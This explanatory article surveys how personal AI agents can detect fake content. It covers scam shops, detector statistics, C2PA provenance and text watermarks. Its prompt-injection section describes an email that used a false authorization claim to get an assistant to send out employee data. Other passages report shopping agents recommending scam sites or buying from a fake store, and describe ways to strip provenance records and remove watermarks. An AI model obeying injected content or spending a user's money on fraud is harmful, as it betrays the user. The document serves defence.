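# How personal AI agents can detect fake content and judge the reliability of sources

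## What a personal agent reads and what it has to judge

A personal agent is an AI system that searches, reads, recommends and acts on behalf of one user. It may be a chatbot with a search tool, a browser that fills in forms, or a program with access to the user's mail and payment card. It works from material that other people wrote, photographed or generated, and some of those people profit when it gets things wrong. For now, shoppers use AI more for looking than for paying. According to Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle transactions. Completing a purchase is also difficult because of security protocols, missing standards and retailers' policies, according to the panel discussion in Fortune's *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them* (2026).

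### From a request to a purchase

Suppose a user asks an agent to find and buy a green sweater with little sheep on it. The agent finds a boutique that offers one for $59.99 instead of $199. It also finds a picture of the sweater, a magazine article about the boutique's elderly owner, who is retiring, and some bad reviews on another site.

*Cozy Sweater, Cold Scam* describes a real case of this kind. Squire, a researcher at the security company F-Secure, saw the sweater in an advertisement in a news app. The boutique belonged to a known network of fraudulent shops, and the magazine, "Handcraft Weekly", was a subpage of the shop's own website. She described the sweater to ChatGPT's Shopping Research feature and gave part of the shop's name. The answer repeated the sale price, the retirement sale and the warning that only six were left, but it also mentioned the negative reviews and recommended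 paying by credit card. The case comes from a company that sells security software, and one test of one product can't give a failure rate, but it shows how many separate pieces of false information a single purchase can involve.

Fake content can enter an agent's work at several points. A search agent queries the web and writes an answer from what it retrieves, and *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into four stages. A personal agent that also buys things has a fifth stage.

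**Retrieval.** The agent turns the request into search queries and opens some of the results. The text of those pages goes straight into the model's context, the material it uses to produce its next output. An attacker can publish a page, as the boutique did, add a comment to a forum page that already ranks well, or get an entry directly into the results through an advertising slot or a compromised search service.

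**Planning.** What the agent has read shapes what it searches for next. After reading about the retirement sale, it might look for more details of the sale instead of looking for other shops that sell sheep sweaters. False data can therefore narrow the search before the agent has compared anything.

Here the agent has to weigh an admiring article against bad reviews. Luo and colleagues point out that most current systems leave this judgement to the model's implicit sense of authority, consistency and timeliness. They treat fetching a bad page and believing it as separate failures, which is useful for diagnosis. The Shopping Research answer included the bad reviews, so retrieval had worked, but the reviews changed little in the recommendation. The shop and the magazine agreed with each other because the same party ran both.

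When the agent writes its answer, it condenses its findings and adds citations. A citation directs the user to a page, but that page may not support the sentence. Luo and colleagues cite a 2023 study of generative search engines in which citations fully supported only about half of the sentences.

The demonstration agent in F-Secure's *Can AI shopping agents be trusted?* kept its user's name, address, date of birth and card details in a database. It was told to find the best spring coat by price and reviews and buy it automatically, so nobody would catch a wrong judgement about the shop before the agent paid. Engadget's *AI browsers may be the best thing that ever happened to scammers* reports a test in which researchers at the security firm Guardio built a fake Walmart site, opened it in Perplexity's Comet browser and told the browser's agent to buy an Apple Watch. The agent completed the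 purchase despite a crooked logo and a wrong web address. Because the researchers had opened the site themselves, the test doesn't show whether the agent would have found the fake shop on its own.

Attackers can also mislead an agent through its memory. *Building Trustworthy AI Agents* (Schneier, 2025) distinguishes attacks that read a user's stored data from attacks that add to it or change it. If an agent stores a note that a fraudulent shop is reliable, the error can affect later tasks long after the original page is gone.

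### Four questions about one page

"Is this fake?" can mean at least four things:

- Is the content *authentic*, that is, is it what it appears to be, such as an unaltered camera recording?
- What is its *provenance*: where did it come from, and how has it changed since?
- How *reliable* is the source: how often is what it says accurate?
- What is the *veracity* of the claim: is this particular statement true?

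For the sweater, the questions are whether the picture is a real photograph, who set up the shop and the magazine, how this seller has treated earlier customers, and whether $59.99 will buy the sweater in the picture. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) base their review, *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, on a similar separation, and argue for judging each technical method by the specific claim it can support.

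An agent has to judge an image's authenticity, its origin, the reliability of its source and the truth of its caption separately, because the answers often differ. *MultiCaption* (Frade, Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga, 2026) documents one such case. In May 2016 the Italian Navy released a picture of an overcrowded migrant boat sinking off the Libyan coast. Seven years later, people posted it in English and Urdu as a picture of a boat disaster off Greece. The photograph is authentic, its origin is on record and the Navy is a sensible source for it, but the later caption is false. An image detector could correctly label the photograph "real", but that wouldn't support the caption. To catch the error, the agent has to find the earlier publication. Even that search can mislead it, because the pages it retrieves may repeat the claim it is checking, as *SAFE-MR* (2026) notes of such cases.

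A signed file can go wrong in another way. C2PA, an industry coalition, maintains a standard for signed provenance records. A C2PA manifest is a cryptographically signed record of a file's origin and edits. If someone alters the file or the record afterwards, the signature no longer fits. Now let the fraudulent boutique sign its own product picture. The signature is valid, the picture has not changed since signing, and there is still no sweater. C2PA states this limit itself: provenance alone cannot show that content is true. For Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a report from Microsoft, trust in the content depends on how far one trusts the signer. That moves the problem from the file to the source. (The coalition's own definition of "authenticity" is also narrower than the everyday one: it covers facts that software can verify as free from tampering.)

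Conversely, an honest shop may use an image generator to illustrate a sweater that it really sells at the stated price. A detector would correctly flag the picture, but an agent that rejected the shop for this reason alone would commit a false rejection, which means dismissing something legitimate.

Sometimes the only thing an agent has to judge is who runs a site. The British shoe and handbag retailer Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026 and no longer has an official website. Scammers put up copies, and ChatGPT recommended such sites to people who asked for the brand's popular bags, according to Futurism's *ChatGPT caught recommending scam products*. The brand's good reputation didn't make these sites trustworthy, because the company did not run them. Shop websites are easy to copy. McCarty Carino (2026) reports that the security firm Netcraft identified 100,000 AI-generated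 websites in one year that impersonated almost 200 brands.

A perfect detector of AI images would probably solve only a minor part of the problem, at least for misleading pictures on social media. *AMMeBa* (2024), a large survey of fact-checked claims, found that false context still accounted for the majority of cases when its data collection ended in November 2023. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) also describes pictures out of context as the largest category of visual misinformation that professional fact-checkers handle. *MMMMM* (Borenstein, Warren and colleagues, 2026) examined newer and broader material, 26,979 image posts on X to which users had attached corrections. The most common mechanism, found in over 7,000 posts, was slanted use of the image, such as adding text that exaggerates what it shows. Fake images, including AI-generated ones, were a smaller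 group, though AI images were more common than in *AMMeBa*. A language model assigned these labels, and two of the researchers accepted 79% of those they checked, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact counts. Both *AMMeBa* and *MMMMM* include only what somebody noticed and corrected, so they may miss very good fakes.

### Why a filter for instructions misses a lie

Much of the work on protecting agents deals with prompt injection, in which retrieved content contains instructions aimed at the agent. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* attributes these instructions to a third party, neither the user nor the AI, who plants them in the conversation. Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, argues that an attacker doesn't need to plant instructions. He sorts attacks by whether the attacker talks to the model directly or leaves something for it to find, and by whether the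 attack consists of instructions or data.

| | Direct: in the user's own message | Indirect: in a document the agent retrieves |
|---|---|---|
| **Instructions** | Classic prompt injection: the user orders the model to play a character that has no rules | Indirect prompt injection: a recipe page contains an order to send bitcoin to a wallet |
| **Data** | Persuasive prompt: the user tells a touching family story to obtain forbidden information | Attack by content: a page promises free flights for life in return for a bitcoin payment |

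The left column covers users who attack the model. A personal agent's user normally wants it to succeed, so the right column is the main concern. The bottom right cell, attack by content, covers false or misleading information that contains no instructions.

Schlichtkrull explains the difference with two offers for a £100 airline ticket. In the first, the seller tells the reader to ignore competitors even if they are cheaper. In the second, the seller promises to refund 90% of the price after three days.

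A filter can catch the first offer because the sentence about competitors is an order that conflicts with the user's wish for a cheap ticket. The system can delete that sentence without losing any information about the ticket. The second offer contains no such order. If the refund promise is honest, the ticket really costs £10, and an agent looking for the cheapest flight should choose it. If the seller is lying, the agent makes the same choice by the same correct reasoning, and the user loses £90. The agent can't tell these cases apart by analysing the wording, which is identical, because they differ only in what the seller does three days later. A filter that blocked all refund promises would block the honest ones too.

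Schlichtkrull doubts that even a clever reader could detect a lie from its style. He cites research in which human experts did no better than chance at spotting deception, and other work in which language models imitated the style of truthful text. The agent therefore needs evidence from outside the page, such as other customers' experience or information about the seller.

The two kinds of attack are less distinct in practice than in the table. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that asked an assistant to send employee details to an outside address and supported the instruction with a lie, that the assistant had full authorization to do so. It worked in half of the tests. OpenAI says that filters that sort incoming text into attacks and ordinary content usually miss such messages, because catching them requires detecting a lie, often without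 the necessary context. Filters are still useful against cruder attacks.

### The basic measures

Most detectors of fake content produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the system flags an item as fake. The *true positive rate* is the share of fakes it flags. The *false positive rate* is the share of real items it flags.

If a detector gives three fake photos scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three real ones 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1, then with a threshold of 0.55 it catches two fakes and wrongly flags one real photo. At 0.3, it catches all three fakes but flags two real photos. At 0.8, it flags no real photos but misses two fakes. So a true positive rate means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

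*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance across all thresholds in one number. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the chance that a random fake scores higher than a random real item, with ties counting as half. In the example, the fake scores higher in six of the nine pairs of one fake and one real photo, so the AUROC is 67%. Guessing gives 50% and perfect ranking gives 100%. An agent cannot tell from AUROC alone where to put its threshold or how many of its alarms will be correct, since that also depends on the base rate, the share of fakes among everything it examines.

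In a detector test, the choice of real items matters as much as the choice of fakes. *SynCred-Bench* (2026), which tests detectors on AI-generated documents and screenshots, includes a separate set of similar-looking real notices, receipts and certificates to count false alarms. Without this set, a detector could score well by flagging everything that resembles a receipt. *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026) contains 600 AI images and 638 real photographs. Human reviewers checked each label against evidence about that image, so a genuine photo with a false caption counts as real. The benchmark therefore measures how well a detector judges whether an image is authentic, but not whether it can spot a false caption.

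Researchers usually measure attacks on agents by the *attack success rate*, the share of test cases in which the agent passes on or recommends what the attacker wanted. One version is Schlichtkrull's "vulnerability rate", the share of misleading documents that a model forwards to its user. Such rates are hard to compare, partly because forwarding a page is a smaller failure than buying from it. The audit of shopping answers in *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) therefore distinguishes answers that show a risky shop from answers that recommend it. The rates also depend on the attacker's access, since someone who can insert a search result has an easier job than someone who publishes a page and hopes the agent finds it. Luo and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state what the attacker knows and can do alongside every success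 rate.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Mathematical and engineering analysis can show what must be true under stated assumptions, but not how often those assumptions hold. For example, it can show that any change to a signed file will break its signature, but how often signers keep their keys safe has to be found out some other way.

Benchmark tests are the best way to compare detectors because they run several systems on the same items with known answers. Their weakness is the selection of items. Jia and colleagues warn that a detector may learn how a dataset's makers processed their files rather than how to recognise generated images, and that average performance on familiar image generators is a poor guide to the worst case. An agent on the open web will eventually meet that worst case, particularly if an attacker can choose the generator.

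In a controlled experiment, researchers change only one thing, such as adding a single planted page (a page meant to mislead the agent) to otherwise identical search results. If the agent's recommendation changes more often than it does between runs without the page, the page is the cause. This kind of experiment doesn't measure how many such pages exist outside the laboratory.

Reports from actual use have the opposite strengths. Squire's sweater case shows that a commercial product passed on a scam in ordinary use. But *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which sorts its sources by what each can support, points out that case reports do not measure how often such incidents happen. An audit with a fixed list of questions can estimate a rate, but only for those questions and for the product as it was that week. Companies' own descriptions are evidence of what a feature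 is supposed to do.

Studies of users are needed because a correct warning helps only if somebody acts on it. Surveys like the one behind the 23% figure record what people say about their trust, which may differ from what they do when offered a discount. Experiments can observe that behaviour, but there are fewer of them. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* reports that earlier research tested detectors for out-of-context pictures on datasets without establishing whether the detectors' verdicts help readers.

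## Mathematical limits on detecting fakes from the content alone

A detector that works from the content alone scores a text or image without checking who runs the site or what other pages report. Its flags are less reliable when fakes are rare, and no detector can fully separate two kinds of content that overlap.

### How often a flag is right

Suppose an agent opens 1,000 pages, of which 20 are fabricated. Its detector catches 95% of fabricated pages and wrongly flags 5% of real ones. That gives 19 correct flags and 49 false alarms, so only 28% of the flags are right. The same detector does much better where fakes are common:

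| | Base rate 2% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated pages among 1,000 | 20 | 300 |
| Correct flags | 19 | 285 |
| False alarms | 49 | 35 |
| Share of flags that are right | 28% | 89% |
| Fabricated pages among those not flagged | 1 of 932 | 15 of 680 |

Jia and colleagues give the share of flags that are right as π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR), where π is the base rate, TPR is the true positive rate and FPR is the false positive rate.

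A flag multiplies the odds that a page is fabricated by TPR/FPR, which is 19 here. At a base rate of 2%, the odds start at 1 to 49, so a flag raises them to 19 to 49. For 90% of flags to be right, the multiplier would have to be 441, so a detector that caught 95% of fakes could wrongly flag only about 0.2% of real pages. When fakes are rare, reducing false alarms therefore makes flags more reliable by much more than catching the last few fakes does.

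*HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for language models that check citations, includes a realistic case in which 2% of references are made up. Only 4% of the flags raised by OpenAI's older model GPT-5.1 would then be right, so a flag would merely double the odds that a reference is made up. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares a single detector of AI-generated images with an ensemble of several. If 1% of images were AI-generated, 57% of the single detector's flags would be right, but only 13% of the ensemble's, because the ensemble wrongly flagged real images 9.4 times as often. Both calculations combine measured error rates with an assumed share of fakes.

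Plain accuracy hides this problem. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a program that calls every image fake would be 79% accurate on its test set of 79 fake and 21 real images. In the example with 20 fabricated pages, the detector is 95% accurate, but a program that called every page real would be 98% accurate.

An agent therefore needs a rough idea of the base rate, which varies across the web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share was 11.6% on the most central sites, judged by the links between sites, and 27.5% on the least central. These figures include both true and false text, so they don't measure the share of fabricated pages.

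Their method does show that a detector can help estimate how many pages are fabricated even when its individual flags are unreliable. In the first example, the detector flags 68 of 1,000 pages, or 6.8%. Anyone who knows both error rates can calculate the base rate from that figure: (6.8% − 5%) / (95% − 5%) = 2%. Visokay and colleagues use a more elaborate version, with separate error rates for different languages and kinds of site. An agent's developer could estimate base rates in a similar way and set a different threshold for each kind of site.

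The result in the last row of the table is reassuring mostly because fabricated pages were rare to begin with. The 5% miss rate also applies only to fakes like those in the detector's test. Jia and colleagues warn that, even after a negative result, the content may have come from a generator the detector has never seen.

### The total-variation bound

Whether any detector can reach the 95% and 5% rates assumed so far depends on how much the two kinds of content overlap. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit for text based on the *total variation distance* (TV) between human writers and a language model. TV is half the sum, over all possible texts, of the absolute difference between the probabilities that the two sources produce each text. It is 0 if the sources produce the same texts equally often, and 1 if no text could come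 from both.

Suppose only three reviews are possible. People write "Great coat" 50% of the time, "Warm and soft" 30% and "Highly recommended" 20%. A language model writes them 40%, 20% and 40% of the time. The differences are 10, 10 and 20 percentage points, and the total variation distance (TV) is half their sum, or 0.2. The best detector flags only "Highly recommended", which catches 40% of the machine reviews and wrongly flags 20% of the human ones. The gap between these two rates equals TV, and no detector can achieve a larger gap from the text of a single review.

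At every threshold, then, TPR is at most FPR + TV. The area under that line, capped at 100%, gives the bound:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

For TV = 0.2 this is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68, so no detector can have an AUROC above 68%. The best detector in the three-review example reaches only 61%, because not every pair of sources allows the maximum. The limit is more severe for an agent that needs few false alarms, since at an FPR of 5% the detector can catch at most 25% of machine texts. If 20 of 1,000 pages are machine-written, it would correctly flag at most 5 of them and falsely flag 49 others. Catching 90% of machine texts with an FPR of 1% requires a TV of at least 0.89.

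*Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) expresses the same limit as an error rate. If human and machine texts are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is (1 − TV)/2, or 40% in this example. Schnell adds that a detector could show for certain that a machine wrote a text only if no human could have written it, which is hardly ever true of ordinary prose.

The bound holds for any two sources with fixed probabilities, provided that the detector sees only one text. The prediction that detection will keep getting harder also assumes that better language models come closer to human text. Sadasivan and colleagues say that this is difficult to test because nobody can list the probabilities of all possible texts. They tested it on artificial sequences of three tokens, and on the GPT-2 models of 2019 after collapsing the vocabulary into five groups. The total variation distance (TV) fell as the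 models grew in both tests, but this is weak evidence about current chatbots, which companies train to give useful answers and not only to imitate human writing.

Good detector results set a lower limit on TV, because TPR − FPR can't exceed it. If a detector really achieves a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5% on some set of texts, TV must be at least 0.9 there. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that the commercial detectors GPTZero and Pangram rarely flagged essays from before ChatGPT, and cites earlier work in which they missed little fully AI-written text. TV is therefore probably still large for unedited machine text. An attacker can shrink it by having a second model paraphrase the text, which Sadasivan and colleagues showed works against several detectors.

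### Many samples from one author

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues replied within weeks in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023). They accept the bound for a single text but argue that a detector can often examine several texts from the same source, such as all the posts of a Twitter account.

An account that has posted 50 reviews, each chosen independently from the same three, is easier to classify than a single review. About 10 of a human account's reviews will read "Highly recommended", compared with about 20 of a machine account's. If the agent flags accounts with 15 or more, it catches 95% of the machine accounts and wrongly flags 6% of the human ones. With a single review, the best it could do was catch 40% and wrongly flag 20%. The probabilities for each review are the same as before, but the TV between whole sets of 50 reviews is at least 0.88.

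In Chakraborty and colleagues' theorem, the number of samples needed to separate the sources grows with 1/TV², so halving TV requires about four times as many. Enough samples will separate the sources as long as TV isn't exactly zero. In one of their experiments, the AUROC of a simple word-counting classifier rose from 73% to 97% when it saw two texts from the same source instead of one. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the extra evidence alone should raise the AUROC to only about 81%, so the paired training data may have helped in some other way.

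The reply doesn't contradict the bound, as Schnell also notes. It changes what the detector gets to see. For a personal agent, the question is how often it has many texts that it knows to be from one author:

- It has many when it looks at an account with years of reviews, a site with hundreds of articles, or a contact whose earlier emails are in the user's mailbox.
- It has one when it looks at a message from an unknown sender, a new shop's only page, or a review from an account that has posted nothing else.

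An attacker can push the agent into the second situation by opening a new account for every review. The agent could pool reviews from different accounts, but only if it already knew that they had the same author. Fifty reviews generated from one prompt may also repeat each other and contain much less information than fifty independent ones. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their theorem to dependent samples, under assumptions about how the dependence is structured, and show that more samples are then required.

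A long text can partly replace many short ones. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) gives tests with guaranteed error rates for a single text of limited length, without treating its words as independent. The tests run a candidate model over the text and measure how improbable each token is under that model, on average. If that model wrote the text, the average settles near a value that can be calculated. This improves on the 2023 theory, but the agent needs a candidate model it can run.

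### Unknown writers and edited images

Both 2023 papers compare one known human distribution with one known machine distribution, but an agent that opens a stranger's page doesn't know how that person writes. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) calculates how this affects false positives, using universities as the example. If 10% of students write so much like a language model that the TV between their texts and its output is at most 0.05, any detector that catches 80% of machine texts must also flag at least 75% of these students' own work. The false positive rate across all students is then at least 7.5%.

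Protecting every student from false accusations lowers the detection rate even further. If no student may face a false positive rate above 1%, and the student whose writing is closest to the machine's is at a distance of 0.05 from it, the detector can catch at most 6% of machine texts. Garland chose these numbers for illustration, and the mathematics is standard. His contribution is to show that diversity among human writers causes false alarms even if language models never improve.

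The problem also affects honest shopkeepers who write product descriptions in a second language or from a template. Schnell describes a 2023 study in which seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, 61.3% of English essays by non-native speakers as AI-written. After ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary of the same essays, the detectors flagged only 11.6%, so using AI made the essays look more human. He also cites a study of graduate admissions tests in which detectors built for that one kind of essay showed no such bias. A personal agent reads every kind of text, so the second result applies less well to it.

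*Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?* (Yao, 2026) adds an attacker who may edit an AI image before the detector sees it. The detector gives each image a score from 0 to 1 for being a real photograph. Yao compares the average score of real photographs with the highest average score the attacker can get for edited AI images. For the best possible detector, the gap between these averages equals the smallest total variation distance (TV) between AI images and photographs that the permitted edits can produce. If editing can reduce the TV from 0.9 to 0.2, no training method can keep the gap above 0.2.

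Yao checked the theorem on artificial images of six bits each, but nobody has calculated this distance for realistic photographs. A small distance would rule out reliable detection from pixels. Even if the distance is large enough for a good detector to exist, a particular product could still fail, for example because attackers can query it and learn how it scores images.

Aczel, Vettor and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection* that if a generator reproduced the distribution of real images perfectly, no detector could do better than always guessing "real" or "fake", whichever is more common. They also trained generators and detectors on 19 datasets of small images. Detection was hardest for very simple datasets, which the generator learned almost perfectly, and for very varied ones, where its errors were harder to notice. In a separate test on medical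 images, detectors did better at higher resolution, which suggests that an agent should check the full-size picture instead of a thumbnail.

### Why style does not reveal truth

All these results concern who or what made the content. It is harder to tell from the text whether a claim is true, because truth also depends on the world outside the text. Schlichtkrull's refund promise, for example, reads the same whether or not the seller means to pay. With fifty texts from the same seller, an agent may be able to tell that a language model wrote them, but not whether the seller will pay.

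Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, compared detecting machine authorship with detecting falsehood. They trained the detector from Grover, a language model for news, separately for each task. It distinguished machine-written articles from human-written ones with 94% accuracy, and reached 95% even when a machine had written only the end of an article, about 1% of the text.

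For the truth test, Grover answered questions about CNN articles, and people labelled the answers true or false. The detector's accuracy fell to 71% when it had to separate true machine text from false machine text. Part of that accuracy came from length, since false answers tended to be longer; on short false answers, accuracy was 62%. The researchers also changed New York Times articles by deleting one "not" or "no" and inserting another elsewhere. Accuracy on these was 53%, little better than guessing.

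Two volunteers tried about 100 of the question-answering cases. One worked from the text alone and did slightly worse than the detector, with an F1 score of 0.68 (F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of fakes caught). The other could consult outside sources and scored 0.84. With only one person in each condition, this result is only suggestive, but it fits the argument that there are limits to detecting fakes from the content alone.

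A current language model would probably beat Grover's detector, because it has learned far more facts. But this knowledge of the world has gaps where an agent needs it most. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Vempala distinguish facts that follow from rules from arbitrary ones, such as who ate what, when and where. If an arbitrary fact wasn't in the training data, a model usually can't work out whether it is true. One such fact is whether a small boutique has a certain sweater in stock.

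In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) prove a related result about learning to recognise falsehood. In their model, a detector receives one true statement after another and must eventually decide whether a language model ever produces a false one. This is impossible for most collections of possible worlds, because a statement the detector hasn't received may be false, or it may be true and not have come up yet. If the detector also receives false statements labelled as false, it can always succeed eventually. The theorem doesn't limit how long this takes, and it assumes that every label is correct, so somebody still has to check the facts used for the labels.

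Machine-made text can also be true, so a detector of AI writing is a poor substitute for a detector of fabrications. Suppose that 240 of 1,000 pages contain AI text, in line with Visokay and colleagues' estimate, and that 20 pages are fabricated, all by AI. A perfect AI detector would flag all 240 pages, but 220 of them, or 92%, would not be fabricated.

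## Signed records and watermarks: what they prove

A detector that works from the content alone has to infer who made it. The camera or program that makes a file can remove this guesswork by attaching a signed record to the file or hiding a watermark in the content. Signed records and watermarks can be far more reliable than a detector, but only if the maker adds them. They are evidence of where the content came from and don't show whether it is true.

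### How a C2PA manifest works

Suppose an honest shop photographs a sweater with a camera that supports the C2PA standard, and then crops the picture. C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the technical specification, divides the work into roughly these steps:

1. **Hash the file.** The camera runs the picture's bytes through a hash function, which turns them into a short code. Changing even one of those bytes produces a different code.
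2. **List the origin.** The camera writes a series of statements, called assertions, such as its model, a small preview of the picture and the hash.
3. **Sign.** The camera signs the list with a private key. A certificate names the signer and contains a matching public key, which lets anyone check the signature but not produce one.
4. **Attach.** The camera embeds the list and the signature in the image file. Together they are the manifest.
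5. **Record edits.** After the crop, the editing program calculates a new hash, writes a second manifest that lists the crop and refers to the first, and signs it with its own key.
6. **Verify.** The agent runs a program called a validator. It checks the signature, checks that the certificate comes from an issuer on C2PA's trust list, recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the newest manifest.

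If every check passes, the agent knows that someone with access to the signer's key signed this record, and that the protected parts of the file haven't changed since. Whether the statements in the record are correct depends on the signer.

A signer can hide an image's AI origin by leaving out one field in its manifest. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) generated 500 images with the model Stable Diffusion XL and wrote two kinds of manifest for them. The honest version named the model and declared the image AI-generated. The misleading version listed only an edit in a program called "PhotoEditor/2.0" and left out the field for AI origin. Both versions had valid signatures because C2PA doesn't require signers to fill in that field. However, the researchers made their own certificates, and a validator that accepts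 only issuers on the trust list should reject them. To pass that check, a real attacker would also need access to a trusted signing tool.

### Lost records, weak cameras and faulty checks

Manifests are easy to lose. A screenshot creates a new file without the manifest. Saving the picture in another format changes its bytes, so the old hash no longer matches even if the picture looks the same. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), most ways of uploading a file also strip the manifest.

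How far a signature can be trusted also depends on where the signing happens. Young and colleagues consider a well-run data centre the most secure option, because its operators have reason to run the signing service honestly. On an ordinary PC, the owner can replace the signing program. Hardware can stop the owner from copying the key, but does little to stop another program from using it. Phones are safer, since Android and iOS can detect whether someone has removed the system's restrictions. Simple cameras often have no secure chip. A signing program on an insecure device will sign any data it receives. *Signing Right Away* (2025) describes how an attacker can feed a fake video stream into such a device, which then gives the fake a genuine signature.

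Adam Horshack got a Nikon Z6 III to sign an AI image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues later ran the image through two validators that C2PA's programme lists as conforming (*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, 2026). Adobe Inspect accepted the signature and Verifieddit rejected it, but neither reported the revocation. C2PA made checking for revocation optional out of concern for users' privacy.

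Golaszewski and colleagues also changed the GPS location in a photo from a Google Pixel 10 Pro without breaking the signature. The standard lets a camera leave such data outside the hash so that users can remove it later. The researchers could also replace the timestamp unnoticed. An agent needs both the location and the time to tell whether a picture of a sinking boat shows this year's disaster or an older one.

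Unaltered files can also fail validation. A picture from a pilot project of Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, even though the file had not changed. Expired certificates are one cause of such failures. C2PA's specification addresses this with a trusted timestamp, which shows that the certificate was valid at signing, but not every signer uses it properly. A failed check therefore warrants further investigation but does not prove tampering.

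Version 2.3 of the standard, from January 2026, adopted some of the team's suggestions and also introduced certificates that record how secure the signing device is. The team says that version 2.4, from April, addressed none of its remaining concerns, and it advises against relying on C2PA for journalism or legal evidence yet. That advice seems too strict for an agent that treats a manifest as one piece of evidence among several. But the agent should check for revoked certificates itself and give more weight to a signature made on a secure server than to one from an unknown camera.

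### Watermarks in text

Plain text has no good place for a manifest, so a watermark has to be in the words themselves. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) proposed a scheme simple enough to calculate by hand.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives every possible next token a score. The watermarking program seeds a random number generator with the previous token and uses it to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The program then adds a small bonus to the scores of the green tokens, and the model picks its next token as usual. The bonus makes the model pick green tokens more often when many words would fit, but makes almost no difference when only one fits, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

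A detector that knows how the lists are made can recreate them without the language model and count the green tokens. It then calculates

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

where T is the number of tokens, g is the number of green ones and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. A person who doesn't know the lists will use about γT green tokens by chance, and z measures how far the text is above that, in standard deviations. With T = 200, γ = 0.5 and g = 130, chance predicts 100 green tokens with a standard deviation of 7.07, so z = 30/7.07, or about 4.2. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set the threshold at 4, which by their calculation wrongly flags about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts.

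In their test with a small language model, 200-token texts contained 159.5 green tokens on average, and the detector caught 98.4% of them. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 texts come from the watermarked model. At these rates, the detector would find almost all 20 and raise 0.03 false alarms on average, compared with 49 for the 95%-accurate detector in the earlier example. This is consistent with the total-variation bound, because the watermark is designed to make the model's output differ from human text in a way that the detector knows.

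The real false positive rate can be higher than the formula predicts, as it was in the tests in *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Repetition is one possible cause, since a phrase that happens to be green counts again each time it appears. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated phrase only once.

The formula also shows why short or reworded texts are a problem:

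| Text | Tokens | Green tokens | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical human text | 200 | 100 | 0 |
| Typical watermarked text | 200 | 160 | 8.5 |
| The same text after rewording that affects half of the tokens | 200 | 130 | 4.2 |
| The same text after rewording that affects 80% of the tokens | 200 | 112 | 1.7 |
| A 20-token excerpt of the watermarked text | 20 | 16 | 2.7 |

A reworded token is green only half the time. Each changed word also changes the lists for the next word, so replacing 50 scattered words affects 100 of the 200 tokens. The 20-token excerpt has the same share of green tokens as the full text but is too short to pass the threshold. A short review could easily be that length. A list of sizes, materials and prices may be undetectable even if it is long, because the model had few words to choose from.

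SynthID-Text, the watermark that Google uses in its Gemini chatbot, chooses words by a different method, which *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes as a tournament. In a three-round example, the model draws eight candidates for the next token, some of which may be the same. A function that depends on a secret key and the last four tokens gives each candidate a score of 0 or 1. The candidates compete in pairs, and the higher score wins, with ties broken at random. The next two rounds use new scores, and the final winner becomes the next token. Unmarked text has an average score of about 0.5, and watermarked text averages higher.

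The green-list bonus makes some words more common than they would be without the watermark. SynthID's tournament avoids this if every match has two competitors, because each word's probability, averaged over the random scores, stays the same. Google compared marked and unmarked versions of Gemini across about 20 million responses and found no significant difference in users' ratings. SynthID still needs enough text and enough freedom in word choice, and paraphrasing weakens the watermark.

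Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, tested how often paraphrasing removes text watermarks. They produced 30 texts with each of three watermarks, had a small language model paraphrase them, and kept only paraphrases with a similar meaning. Among texts whose watermark was detected before paraphrasing, all 100 paraphrases of green-list texts lost the watermark, as did 58 of 59 paraphrases of SynthID texts. But the watermarks were weak to start with. Before paraphrasing, the detectors found only 9 of the 30 green-list texts and 6 of the 30 SynthID texts, compared with 98.4% in the original green-list test. The SynthID version was also an open-source copy, not Google's own system, and its detector wrongly flagged 10 of 184 paraphrased human texts as watermarked.

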